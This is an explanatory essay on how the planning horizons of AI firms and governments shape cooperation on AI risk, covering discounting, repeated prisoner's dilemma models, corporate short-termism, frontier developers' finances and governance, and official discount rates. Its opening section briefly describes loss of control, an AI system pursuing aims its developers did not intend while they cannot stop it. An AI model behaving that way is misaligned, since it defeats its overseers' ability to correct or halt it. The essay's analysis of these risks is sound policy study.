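# Time horizons of states and firms in coordinating on AI risk

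## What a time horizon is and how it affects cooperation

Artificial intelligence (AI) developers compete with one another, and so do their states, but they share a danger because AI systems may do harm well beyond the firm or country that built them. Coordinating on AI risk means that several of these actors together accept limits, such as a slower pace of training, that each would refuse alone. Whether they do so depends partly on how far ahead each of them looks. The common claim that governments care about stability over decades, while competing firms look only a few months or years ahead, may be true but needs testing. A government can face an election next spring, and a firm's founders can hold their shares for thirty years.

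The risks from AI include misuse, loss of control and ordinary accidents. Misuse is when someone uses a capable model to do harm, such as attacking computer networks. Loss of control is when a system pursues aims its developers did not intend and they cannot stop it. Ordinary accidents at one developer harm everyone, including its competitors. Limiting any of these risks requires frontier developers (the firms that train the most capable general AI models at a given time) to agree with each other and with the states that can regulate them. It also requires agreement among states, because one country's rules do not bind another country's firms.

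### Discounting

A time horizon is how far ahead an actor weighs consequences when making a decision. Economists mostly measure it through the discount rate, the yearly rate at which an actor marks down future gains and losses. At a rate r, an amount X that arrives in t years is worth X / (1 + r)^t today.

An actor that discounts the future at 3% a year counts a loss of 100 in twenty years as about 55 today, while one that discounts at 12% counts it as about 10. If a precaution costs 30 today and is certain to prevent the loss, the first actor should buy it and the second should not, even if they agree on every fact about the danger. If the loss is fifty years away, the figures fall to about 23 and 0.35.

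If the same loss is only two years away, however, it has a present value of 94 at a 3% discount rate and 80 at 12%, so both actors buy the precaution. Many of the people most worried about AI expect the danger soon. If they are right about the timing, ordinary impatience is a poor explanation for neglecting the danger.

Dividing 1 by the yearly discount rate gives a rough time horizon, which is about 33 years at 3% and about 8 years at 12%. A single yearly rate doesn't describe horizons that end abruptly well. For example, a minister who leaves office in eighteen months may care a good deal about what happens in month seventeen and very little about month nineteen.

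An actor may also discount the future because it doubts that the present situation will last. Suppose an arrangement can end at any moment, at a constant rate of h a year. The chance that it survives t years is e^(−ht). A payoff that depends on its survival has a present weight of e^(−(r + h)t), so the discount rate r and the ending rate h add. (This continuous form of discounting gives nearly the same answers as the yearly form, 55 and 9 for the loss of 100 in twenty years.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that it makes little mathematical difference whether a player discounts the next round or doubts that there will be one.

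### Hold back or race

The prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied at the RAND Corporation in 1950, fits two AI developers reasonably well. In each round, each developer either holds back or races, meaning it develops capabilities as fast as possible regardless of the state of safety. If both hold back, each gets a reward R. If both race, each gets P. If only one races, it gets the temptation payoff T and the other gets S. The game is a dilemma when T > R > P > S. Each developer then does better by racing, whatever its rival does, but both end up worse off than if both had held back.

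Developers' public statements give some evidence of how they rank these outcomes. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so," and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, take the exchange as a sign that each firm would like to slow down if its rivals did. That fits R > P. It might even mean R > T, in which case no firm would want to race while the others paused, and each would need only assurance that the others would pause too. However, executives have reasons to sound cautious in public, so it is safer to assume that firms are still tempted to race (T > R).

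The game ends in a race if it is played only once. Repetition changes this because a developer that races in one round can lose its rival's restraint in the next. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, gave this effect its usual name, the shadow of the future. The next round must matter enough to the players that cheating now would leave them worse off. Axelrod's best-known example is the western front in 1915, where soldiers often left the enemy's ration wagons alone because the enemy could shell theirs in return. The same small units faced each other for long enough to make that threat credible.

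Cooperation can last only if players care enough about the next round. The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. Suppose each developer plays a strategy called grim trigger, which means holding back until the other races and then racing forever.

A developer that keeps holding back gets R in every round, which is worth

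R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

If it races now, it gets T once and P in every later round, worth

T + δP / (1 − δ).

Holding back is at least as good when R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ). Multiplying through by (1 − δ) and collecting the terms in δ gives the condition for lasting cooperation:

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

The numerator, T − R, is the one-round gain from racing first. The denominator, T − P, is the difference between the payoff from racing first and the payoff from a round of mutual racing. With Axelrod's payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. At that value, racing first and continuing to cooperate are both worth a total of 6.

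No other strategy can sustain cooperation at a lower discount factor than grim trigger, but it is dangerous to use. It came 52nd of 62 in the second of Axelrod's computer tournaments, in which programs sent in by game theorists and amateurs played this game against each other. Axelrod (2000), in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, explains that one experiment by the other side, or one false alarm, sets off a punishment that never ends and hurts both. False alarms seem likely among AI developers, who can easily mistake a rival's routine model release for an attempt to race ahead.

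A player using Tit for Tat, which won both tournaments, holds back first and then copies the rival's last move. The player forgives a rival who returns to holding back, but sustaining cooperation this way requires more patient players. The discount factor must exceed both (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S), so with the same payoffs it must be above about 0.67.

Passing the test makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Two very patient developers will both race if each expects the other to, because neither gains by stopping alone. A long horizon can also lead each side to hold out for better terms, a problem the political scientist James Fearon raised about international agreements.

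The argument also fails if both players know which round is the last. Nobody can punish cheating in the last round, so both players race then. Since they will race in the last round whatever happens, neither has a reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. However, real people playing long games of known length mostly cooperate until the final few rounds, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Even so, if every developer expected the race to finish on a particular date, restraint would be harder to sustain in the months before it.

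### Impatience against the end of the race

An impatient firm might discount the future at 15% a year. If developers see each other's moves once a year, its discount factor is e^(−0.15), or about 0.86, well above the 0.5 needed to sustain cooperation at these payoffs. The discount rate would have to reach about 69% a year for impatience alone to break cooperation.

The race might also end for good if one developer builds a system so capable that the others can never catch up. After that, neither side could reward or punish the other. If this happens at a rate of 1 a year, so that the average wait is one year, the discount factor falls to e^(−1.15), about 0.32, and cooperation fails. It would fail even for a perfectly patient firm, whose discount factor would be only e^(−1), about 0.37.

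If the developers see each other's moves every three months, the discount factor between moves is e^(−1.15/4), or about 0.75. The threshold is still 0.5, because quarterly payoffs are all smaller than yearly ones by the same proportion, so cooperation becomes possible again.

| Case | Discount factor | Worth of holding back | Worth of racing first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% a year, moves seen yearly | 0.86 | 21.5 | 11.2 |
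| The same, and the race may end at a rate of 1 a year | 0.32 | 4.4 | 5.5 |
| The same, with moves seen every three months | 0.75 | 12.0 | 8.0 |

(The last row counts in quarterly payoffs, so its figures compare with each other and not with those above.)

These calculations are only illustrative, because the payoffs are Axelrod's textbook numbers and nobody has measured the rate at which an AI race might end. They do show that cooperation depends on when developers expect the race to end and how soon they expect to learn of each other's moves. With yearly moves and a 15% discount rate, cooperation fails only if the developers expect the race to end within about 22 months on average. Even if they expect it to end in a year on average, cooperation survives under grim trigger if each developer learns of the other's moves within about seven months, and under Tit for Tat within about four.

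Axelrod thought arms control agreements could be stable only if each side can detect violations soon enough to respond. The same reasoning applies to AI in more elaborate models. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that a lower discount rate favours restraint and that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain.

The illustration is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes the race is equally likely to end whether or not the developers hold back, although slower development should delay the end. If mutual restraint cuts the rate at which the race ends from once a year to once every four years, holding back is worth about 9.1, compared with 5.5 for racing first, and cooperation holds even if the developers move once a year.

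In another respect it is too optimistic about cooperation, because it leaves out the possibility that whoever races is more likely to win. This possibility has little to do with anyone's time horizon.

### A patient firm can still race

Public argument tends to conflate a short horizon, an externality and a contest for a prize. An externality is a cost that an actor imposes on others and ignores in its own decision. A contest rewards an actor for being ahead of its rivals, whatever level any of them reaches. All three push developers to move faster, but they affect different parts of the cooperation condition.

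A short horizon lowers δ. A contest raises T, the payoff for racing while the other holds back. Raise T from 5 to 20 and the threshold climbs from 0.5 to 0.89, so the firm at 15% a year with yearly moves now races. At T = 100 the threshold is 0.98, and even a firm that discounts at 3% a year races. (With a temptation that large the two could in theory do better by taking turns, but a prize that one firm wins for good leaves no turns to take.)

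An externality changes the gap between R and P. Suppose restraint costs both developers revenue and prevents harm only to outsiders. Each firm may then get 2 from mutual restraint and 3 from mutual racing, which puts the threshold at (5 − 2)/(5 − 3), or 1.5. No discount factor can be that high. The firms no longer face a dilemma with each other, since both prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, but their interests conflict with everyone else's.

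In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan builds the same separation into a model of AI laboratories. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the future profits of all of them, but each weighs only its own loss when it speeds up. Arriving early also improves a laboratory's odds of winning a commercial prize. The laboratories are fairly patient, discounting the future at 0.25% a month, or 3% a year, and they still race. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that they would, so the race itself is not a finding. In the model's equations, however, the prize gives each laboratory a reason to hurry even when the discount rate is zero.

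An older version of this debate concerns the stock market. Critics accuse impatient shareholders of making firms cut research and buy back their own shares, and also of making them pollute and mistreat workers. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Is Stock Market Short-Termism?* (2022), a post by the Harvard law professor Mark Roe, accepts the first charge as a real question about time horizons, on which the evidence is divided, and rejects most of the second. A firm that leaks toxins into the groundwater for decades has a long-term strategy, and it pollutes because the harm falls on other people.

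Which remedies can work depends on whether a harm comes from short horizons or from firms passing their costs to others. Roe (2022), in *Does stock market short-termism make capitalism irresponsible?*, attributes climate harm mainly to the corporation's capacity to pass its costs to others. Taxes on share trading, or lower taxes on gains from shares held for longer, might lengthen a firm's horizon, but Roe expects them to do little or nothing about climate change.

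A far-sighted firm has some self-interested reason to avoid harming outsiders, because the harm can eventually come back to it as lawsuits, regulation or lost customers. This reason applies only to the extent that the firm actually bears those losses. Even then, a firm that discounts at 12% a year counts a fine twenty years away at about a tenth of its size.

How much reason AI developers have to prevent a harm depends on who would suffer it. A catastrophic loss of control would ruin the developers along with everyone else, so self-interest gives them some reason to prevent it, though less than the public has. Misuse mostly harms other people, so two developers could agree to let it continue even if both are patient. A government has a reason to count those losses even when it looks no further than the next election, because many of the people harmed are its own citizens. It gives less weight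 to victims abroad unless their own governments press the matter.

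## How far ahead AI firms plan

A firm's time horizon depends on who makes its decisions and what happens to them if results disappoint. Pressure on managers from investors and rivals can shorten that horizon even if everyone at the firm would rather plan for decades.

### What shortens a firm's horizon

Investors expect a yearly return because they could put their money elsewhere. Managers turn that expectation into a hurdle rate, the lowest expected return at which the firm will fund a project. The hurdle rate acts as the firm's discount rate, so a higher one rules out more projects that pay off late.

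Listed companies in the United States report their profits every quarter, and analysts publish forecasts of those profits. Managers who expect to fall short of a forecast can raise profits immediately by postponing research, maintenance or hiring, though the damage may take years to appear.

Managers' pay and tenure can further shorten a firm's planning horizon. Suppose a chief executive expects to leave in four years and earns a bonus that depends on each year's profit. A precaution that costs money now and prevents losses only from the sixth year onwards would reduce the executive's pay, even if the firm gained from it overall. Paying the executive in shares helps only if investors recognise the precaution's value before the executive sells.

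Each time a firm sells new shares to raise capital, a higher valuation lets its existing owners keep more of it. If it sells $30 billion of new shares at a valuation of $1 trillion, they give up about 3% of the firm. At a valuation of $500 billion, they give up nearly 6%. The owners therefore want good news just before a funding round, and for an AI developer the obvious good news is a new model.

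Competition can shorten a firm's planning horizon even without pressure from investors. A six-week delay in launching a drug takes up about 0.6% of a twenty-year patent. For an AI model that would have led its rivals for six months, the same delay takes up nearly a quarter of the lead, assuming rivals keep to their schedules. Even if the two firms' owners are equally patient, the AI developer has a much stronger reason to care about six weeks.

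### Evidence from ordinary companies

In autumn 1990, Poterba and Summers surveyed the chief executives of Fortune 1,000 companies about how they judged investments. *A CEO Survey of U.S. Companies' Time Horizons and Hurdle Rates* (1995) reports an average hurdle rate of 12.2% after inflation, well above the average return that shareholders had earned. The executives also believed that their firms had shorter horizons than their main competitors in Europe and especially in Asia.

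A high hurdle rate doesn't necessarily mean a firm is impatient. Jagannathan, Meier and Tarhan argue in *The Cross-Section of Hurdle Rates for Capital Budgeting* that firms add a premium to their cost of capital because many projects can wait. A firm that commits its money and staff now may have to turn down a better project next year, so it holds out for a high return. The comparison with Asia is even weaker evidence, because it records what American executives believed about their rivals while losing markets to them.

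Waiting is also less valuable when a rival may take the opportunity first, as in a race. AI developers therefore have less reason than most firms to be choosy about investments, and they may spend heavily without being more patient than anyone else.

More direct evidence comes from asking managers what they would sacrifice. *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed another 20. In this sample, 78% said they would give up long-term value to smooth earnings, which means making reported profits fluctuate less. The executives preferred to do this by changing what the firm did, even at some long-term cost, rather than by using permitted accounting choices to reach the same figure. Changing what the firm does is more harmful, since an accounting choice changes only the report.

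Managers gave understandable reasons for this. They expected investors to react severely to a missed target, and finance chiefs who disliked the system felt they had to "play the game or risk losing their jobs", as Rajgopal put it in *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business. However, the 78% figure doesn't measure how much value they gave up. A small sacrifice might benefit shareholders if steadier profits make the firm look less risky and lower its cost of capital.

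A later survey by the consultancy McKinsey and Canada's public pension investor had similar results. Bailey, Bérubé and colleagues (2014) report that 79% of executives and board members felt the most pressure to deliver financial results within two years. The sponsors were campaigning for longer horizons, and the survey figure does not show how many respondents gave in to the pressure.

Surveys can't show whether firms that face more pressure behave differently. In *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2015) compared listed American firms with private firms that were similar in the available data. Their database had about 300,000 yearly observations of firms between 2001 and 2011, according to Asker and Ljungqvist in *Public Companies Exhibit Investment Myopia*. Listed firms invested substantially less than private ones and responded less to changes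 in their investment opportunities.

The gap between listed and private firms was widest in industries where share prices react most to earnings news. This is the study's best evidence for short-termism, because most other differences between the two groups would not produce the same pattern. The comparison still rests on the assumption that closely held private firms face less short-term pressure. Firms also choose whether to list, and those that do may differ in ways the data don't capture. Some private owners may also invest too much because no outside shareholder can stop them.

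Critics think the charge of short-termism is overstated. The bank Credit Suisse (2014) argued that short-termism is very difficult to prove and that some firms have legitimate reasons for shortening their horizons. A maker of fast-changing products, for example, has little use for a fifteen-year product plan. The economist Steven Kaplan argued in 2018 that if American firms had been as short-termist as people had claimed for decades, the neglected investments should eventually have reduced profits, but profits were close to record levels. Mark Roe adds that American firms' spending on research has risen over the long run.

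These replies are fairly persuasive about ordinary investment but less reassuring about rare disasters. A firm that skips a precaution against an accident that happens once in fifty years will probably have higher profits in the other forty-nine. High profits across the economy therefore can't show that firms prepare well for dangers they have not yet experienced.

### Money at the frontier developers

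Frontier developers invest enormous sums, so they don't show the underinvestment that most of these researchers were looking for. Anthropic's accounts, which became public when it prepared to list on Nasdaq in November 2026, show how far ahead it has committed itself and how soon it needs the money.

Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion and a net loss of $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). About $94.3 billion of the loss is a non-cash accounting charge. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and its liability for those notes grew as its valuation rose. Its operating loss in the third quarter was only $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026).

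Anthropic was not running out of cash either. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, his reading of the company's registration filing, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) puts its cash on hand before the listing at $131 billion, out of $141 billion raised, and reports a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year.

The pressure comes more from what Anthropic has promised to pay. By November it had disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, and much of the rest runs through 2045. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would bring in about $68 billion in revenue over a year, slightly less than the $70.7 billion due, and it also has staff and other costs to cover.

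Anthropic's customers have made no comparable commitments. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, but Anthropic must pay much of its computing bill regardless. The company told investors that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. It is offering discounts to businesses that sign non-cancellable multi-year contracts, which would reduce the mismatch.

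Contracts that run to 2045 are some evidence that Anthropic plans far ahead, since it would be unlikely to sign them if it cared only about next year. But fixed payments also make the near future more important, because Anthropic needs steady income to meet them. Its reserves give it some room. The $131 billion alone would cover the payments due by September 2027 almost twice over, so Anthropic could afford a delay of a few weeks, but a lasting loss of customers would be much more serious.

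Anthropic's listing brought in new owners and raised a record $81.3 billion, with shares sold at $83 and opening at $111.50 on 19 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, promised that day that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure" over the pace of training and deployment. The comparison of listed and private firms gives some reason to doubt that a newly listed company can keep such a promise.

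An early test came eleven days later, when Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety. Its shares rose 15.9% that day, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (WPXI). Investors who cared only about the next few quarters should have been inclined to sell.

But one day's trading is weak evidence. Shares in AI companies were swinging widely at the time, and Anthropic's had fallen to about $92 before the announcement. In the same essay, Amodei also called for laws that would restrain his competitors and for tighter export controls on chips, both of which could help Anthropic commercially. Still, the rise suggests that shareholders don't always punish a short delay.

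In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, ruled out taking the company public that year. The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) linked the decision to concern about the pace of AI development. In June, Dina's *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (2026) had reported that Altman was holding out for a higher valuation. Both explanations may be true. OpenAI was willing to wait in either case, but waiting for a higher valuation doesn't show whether it would also wait for the sake of safety.

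Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in November that the company would probably be ready to list in 2027. It had meanwhile stepped up its private fundraising, according to UA.News' *OpenAI may be ready for IPO in 2027, Brockman says*. While it stays private, OpenAI doesn't have to publish quarterly reports, but it still has to impress investors. It is therefore a poor match for the closely held private firms that Asker and colleagues assumed to be free of much of this pressure, and its behaviour may change less after a listing than their results suggest.

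### How long a lead lasts

According to WPXI, Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to twelve months. He had an interest in making the sacrifice look large. But if he is roughly right, and the leading company is three months ahead of the next, six weeks is half its lead.

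Anthropic's sales offer some support for his view. Its revenue grew by about 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which would be very fast for almost any other company but was a slowdown for Anthropic. Mowshowitz attributes much of the slowdown to customers disliking several of Anthropic's models while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. He also mentions claims that customers use AI less in the summer, so the slowdown is only a rough measure of how much revenue a firm loses by falling behind. But it suggests that large customers notice which model is better and can move their spending within months.

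In the discounting formula, the rate at which a firm's lead ends is added to the discount rate. If a lead lasts six months on average, it ends at a rate of 2 a year, so a discount rate of 10% makes the combined rate 2.1. A dollar of profit that the firm will receive in a year only if it stays ahead throughout is then worth e^(−2.1), or about 12 cents, today. An owner who didn't discount the future at all would still value it at only about 14 cents.

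That calculation applies only to a firm's lead over its rivals. A developer that falls behind keeps its researchers, its computing contracts and many of its customers, and it may lead again with its next model. Its managers can sensibly plan data centres twenty years ahead while debating release dates in weeks, and they may look only months ahead when they decide how long to test a model. A single figure for an AI firm's horizon is therefore misleading.

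Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that failing to keep developing the most advanced models could harm its business. Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI systems to do the work of improving AI. If so, Anthropic has a commercial reason to rush to develop one of the capabilities that safety researchers worry about most.

More than 1,200 employees of the leading companies signed a petition that gave a similar account of the pressure. It said that no laboratory could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Employees have reason to blame rival companies, but the pressure they describe comes from those rivals, so patient shareholders would not remove it.

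### Founders, trusts and foundations

Anthropic protects its managers from impatient shareholders more than most listed companies do. Its seven founders control a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Public investors can buy only one of the company's five classes of stock. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, compares the arrangement with the control Zuckerberg and Musk hold over their own companies.

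Founders who can't lose a shareholder vote have one less reason to plan for the short term, because they can accept a bad year. But control doesn't guarantee that they will plan further ahead. They can also race for as long as they like if they believe that being first matters more than anything else, and they still depend on staff who own shares and can leave, and on suppliers who expect payment.

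The protection should partly outlast the founders' control. After most of the founders have left and their special share has gone, the board will split into three groups that serve three-year terms, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains. An investor would then have to win at least two yearly elections to replace most of the directors.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Under Delaware law, its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the company's stated public purpose and the interests of people it affects. That purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Anthropic has warned investors that it might delay or abandon opportunities for this reason, at the expense of near-term shareholder value, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested before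 the filing that some investors may value the stock lower as a result. A lower share price would make it more expensive to raise capital.

In practice, this status allows directors to be patient more than it requires them to be. They decide how to strike the balance, and only shareholders can sue them for getting it wrong. Outsiders harmed by a rushed release could not enforce the public purpose in court, although they might have other claims.

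Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to choose company directors. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a design in which five trustees would choose more directors over time, eventually a majority of the board. The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, but they can appoint directors who would.

Mowshowitz doubts that the trust would be much of a check on safety. He thinks it looks well suited to overseeing a company, but he sees little to suggest that the trustees would focus on the dangers of AI. Their independence from profits gives them one less reason to hurry, but to judge when a model needs another month of testing, they depend largely on what the company's staff tell them.

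OpenAI has a similar arrangement. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of the company that builds and sells the models, and that company has been a public benefit corporation since 2025. Large investments give both firms another reason to be careful, since a developer that expects decades of profit has more to lose from a disaster or a ban.

Neither Anthropic's trust nor the OpenAI Foundation is publicly known to have made managers postpone a model they wanted to train or release. This doesn't prove that the trust has no effect, because the trustees might have influenced decisions privately, or managers might have avoided proposals they expected the board to reject. The delay of November 2026 doesn't show whether it has an effect either, because Amodei announced and defended that decision himself.

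The closest thing to a confrontation came in November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman. The directors said he had not been candid with them, and did not cite the timing of a product. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

The directors had the legal power to dismiss him but could not run the company without its staff. Anthropic's trustees would face the same difficulty, and according to Mowshowitz, the company's rules also let the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

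## How far ahead governments plan

A state usually outlives the firms it regulates, and its people bear much of the harm those firms cause. But the politicians and officials who act for the state may leave their posts within a few years. How far ahead a government plans depends on how much the state's long life affects their decisions.

### Why a state might look further ahead

Reading about the Chinese warlords of the 1920s led the economist Mancur Olson to compare bandits who rove with bandits who settle (Olson 1993, *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*). Roving bandits take what they find and move on, so their victims have little reason to plant or build anything, and there is soon little left to steal. A bandit strong enough to keep the others out does better by settling down and taking a regular share as tax. He leaves his subjects enough to make work worthwhile because he wants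 to tax next year's harvest too. The warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed his territory heavily, but he also suppressed roving bandits, and most people there apparently preferred him to the bandits.

Olson says that such a ruler has an "encompassing interest" in his territory, because he gains from whatever makes it richer. If he collects a third of any rise in national income, another dollar for roads or public order is worth spending as long as it raises national income by at least $3. A ruling majority in a democracy has a larger stake, because its members also earn a living in the economy. If they receive a third of national income in tax and earn another third in the market, the dollar is worth spending as long as it raises national income by at least $1.50.

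The same argument applies to disasters. If an AI failure costs a country $300 billion in income, a government that collects a third of national income loses $100 billion in revenue. But the firm responsible can't lose more than it is worth, and it may lose much less if nobody can prove the cause.

A ruler with a large stake plans for the long term only if he expects to stay in power. If a workshop is worth 100 and yields 8 a year in tax, a king who expects to reign for decades gains more by leaving it alone, but one who expects to lose his throne within a year gains more by seizing it. At the extreme, such a king behaves like a roving bandit. Olson suggests that subjects therefore had good reason to be sincere when they wished their king a long life.

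States last longer than most firms. *The Mortality of Companies* (Daepp et al., 2015) found that about half of listed American companies disappear within roughly ten years, often because another company buys them. Few states disappear, but their governments change much more often.

### Official discount rates

Some governments publish the rate at which they discount the future. The UK Treasury's *Green Book*, its guide to appraising public spending, has long used 3.5% a year after inflation for the first 30 years. The rate then falls in steps, reaching 1% for effects more than 300 years away.

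The initial 3.5% has three parts. Simple impatience accounts for 0.5%, and another 1% allows for a catastrophe that would wipe out a policy's benefits or radically change them. The remaining 2% reflects an expectation that people will be richer in future, so an extra pound will matter less to them.

The White House budget office uses a document called Circular A-4 to tell US agencies how to weigh the costs and benefits of regulations. The 2003 version asked agencies to discount future costs and benefits at both 3% and 7% a year. The 7% rate was an estimate of what private investment earns before tax. In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced both rates with 2%, and lower rates for very distant effects. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to bring back the 2003 version.

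| Discount rate, after inflation | Present value of a loss of 100 in 20 years | In 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| US guidance of 2023, 2% | 67 | 37 |
| US guidance of 2003, lower rate, 3% | 55 | 23 |
| UK *Green Book*, 3.5%, then 3% after year 30 | 50 | 20 |
| US guidance of 2003, upper rate, 7% | 26 | 3 |
| Average hurdle rate in the 1990 survey of American firms, 12.2% | 10 | 0.3 |

These figures support the claim that governments look further ahead than firms, but they exaggerate the difference because firms' hurdle rates reflect more than impatience. Official rates also apply only to policies that officials appraise using them, and ministers can ignore the result.

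The American rates also changed twice within fifteen months. A loss fifty years away had a present value of 37 under one president and either 23 or 3 under the next, although nobody had learned anything new about the future. A firm deciding whether to invest in safety could not rely on either set of rates lasting.

### What voters reward

Elected politicians have less reason to prevent disasters if voters reward them only for helping afterwards. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether voters do this, using data on federal spending, storm and flood damage, and presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in more than 3,000 American counties. They compared each county with itself over time and allowed for national swings.

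The president's party gained votes in counties that received more disaster relief spending. An increase from $1 to $10 per person added about 0.77 percentage points to the party's vote share in a county, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences, had no detectable effect on votes.

Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on disaster preparedness prevented about $7.37 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in total. Yet the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

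The $7.37 estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a range from about $1.60 to $13. Even $1.60 would be a good return within four years. The estimate is also an average return, so if the government had already funded the best projects, the next dollar would prevent less damage.

The study's tests suggest that voters cared more about who received the money than about when the benefits arrived, despite the title's emphasis on short-sightedness. Voters ignored even preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term. They rewarded relief only when it reached individuals as direct payments, and gave no credit for shared benefits such as clearing debris. The result on preparedness doesn't fully rule out impatience, however, since a levee finished this year protects nobody until the next flood.

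More recent evidence suggests that voters do value disaster prevention. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) surveyed Americans in 2021 and 2023 and found that large majorities wanted more prevention, even if it meant higher taxes or less relief. Respondents also said they would reward candidates more for prevention than for relief. Ballot measures to fund prevention passed about as often as other measures, so voters also supported it at the polls.

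Both studies may be right. People see prevention described in a survey or on a ballot paper, but in an ordinary election they may never hear about a levee that held. Gilens and colleagues also cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief. If voters undervalue prevention because they don't hear about it, telling them what it achieved might help more than trying to make them patient. A politician who had prevented an AI accident would face the same difficulty, because voters wouldn't see the damage that had been avoided.

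Elections can also affect the timing of policy. In 1975 the economist William Nordhaus described a political business cycle, in which a government stimulates the economy before an election and the resulting inflation comes afterwards. Brender and Drazen (2005) studied budgets across many democracies and found that election-year deficits were largely confined to new ones. Voters with more experience of elections and better information about the budget may recognize the tactic, but they are less likely to notice when a government fails to take a precaution.

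### Plans a government will want to break

Even a perfectly patient government with no election to fight can fail to carry out its own plan. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained why in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), with the example of a flood plain. The best plan is for nobody to build there, so the government announces that it will provide no flood defences. But once people have built houses, the best choice is to protect them. Builders foresee this and build anyway. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan today is one the government will later want to abandon.

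A threat to punish an AI developer could fail in the same way. Suppose a government promises to shut down any AI system whose developer skipped a safety test that costs 5. Once businesses across the country depend on an untested system, shutting it down would cost 50, while leaving it on adds an expected harm of 30. A government that weighs both leaves it on. A developer that expects this skips the test, and the country bears an expected loss of 30 instead of 5.

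Greater patience wouldn't solve this problem. The government in the example already counts all the future harm, and it relents because a shutdown would by then be worse than the danger. It could avoid the problem by acting before the system is widely used, or by giving the decision to someone who can't easily relent.

### Whether autocracies plan further ahead

Autocrats face no regular elections, so they might seem better placed to plan for decades. Olson concedes that democratic leaders may have shorter horizons than typical autocrats, and that democracies are less efficient as a result. Secure autocrats may also behave better, since Clague, Keefer, Knack and Olson (1996) found that property and contracts tended to be safer the longer an autocrat had been in power. China's government has followed long plans for railways and industry that would be hard to sustain through several changes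 of ruling party.

But a secure autocrat may want something other than a rich country. In *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), a Marginal Revolution post, the economist Tyler Cowen objects that Olson's argument treats rulers much like profit-maximising owners, and gives Stalin and Mao as counterexamples. Both ruled for decades, pursued long-term plans for industry and agriculture, and presided over famines that killed millions. Olson himself says that autocrats do the most harm to society through their appetite for military power, prestige and territory.

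Autocrats also find it harder to make credible promises. No independent court can make an absolute ruler keep his word, and nobody else has the authority to decide who succeeds him. Olson therefore expects fast growth under a capable dictator to last only one or two reigns. In secure democracies, people set up trusts for their great-grandchildren, which suggests that they expect the law to outlast any government.

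In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Jones and Olken examined whether economic growth changed after national leaders died in office from illness or accident. It tended to change after the deaths of autocrats but not of democratic leaders. An autocracy's plans therefore seem to depend heavily on one person, whose horizon may shorten with age or illness.

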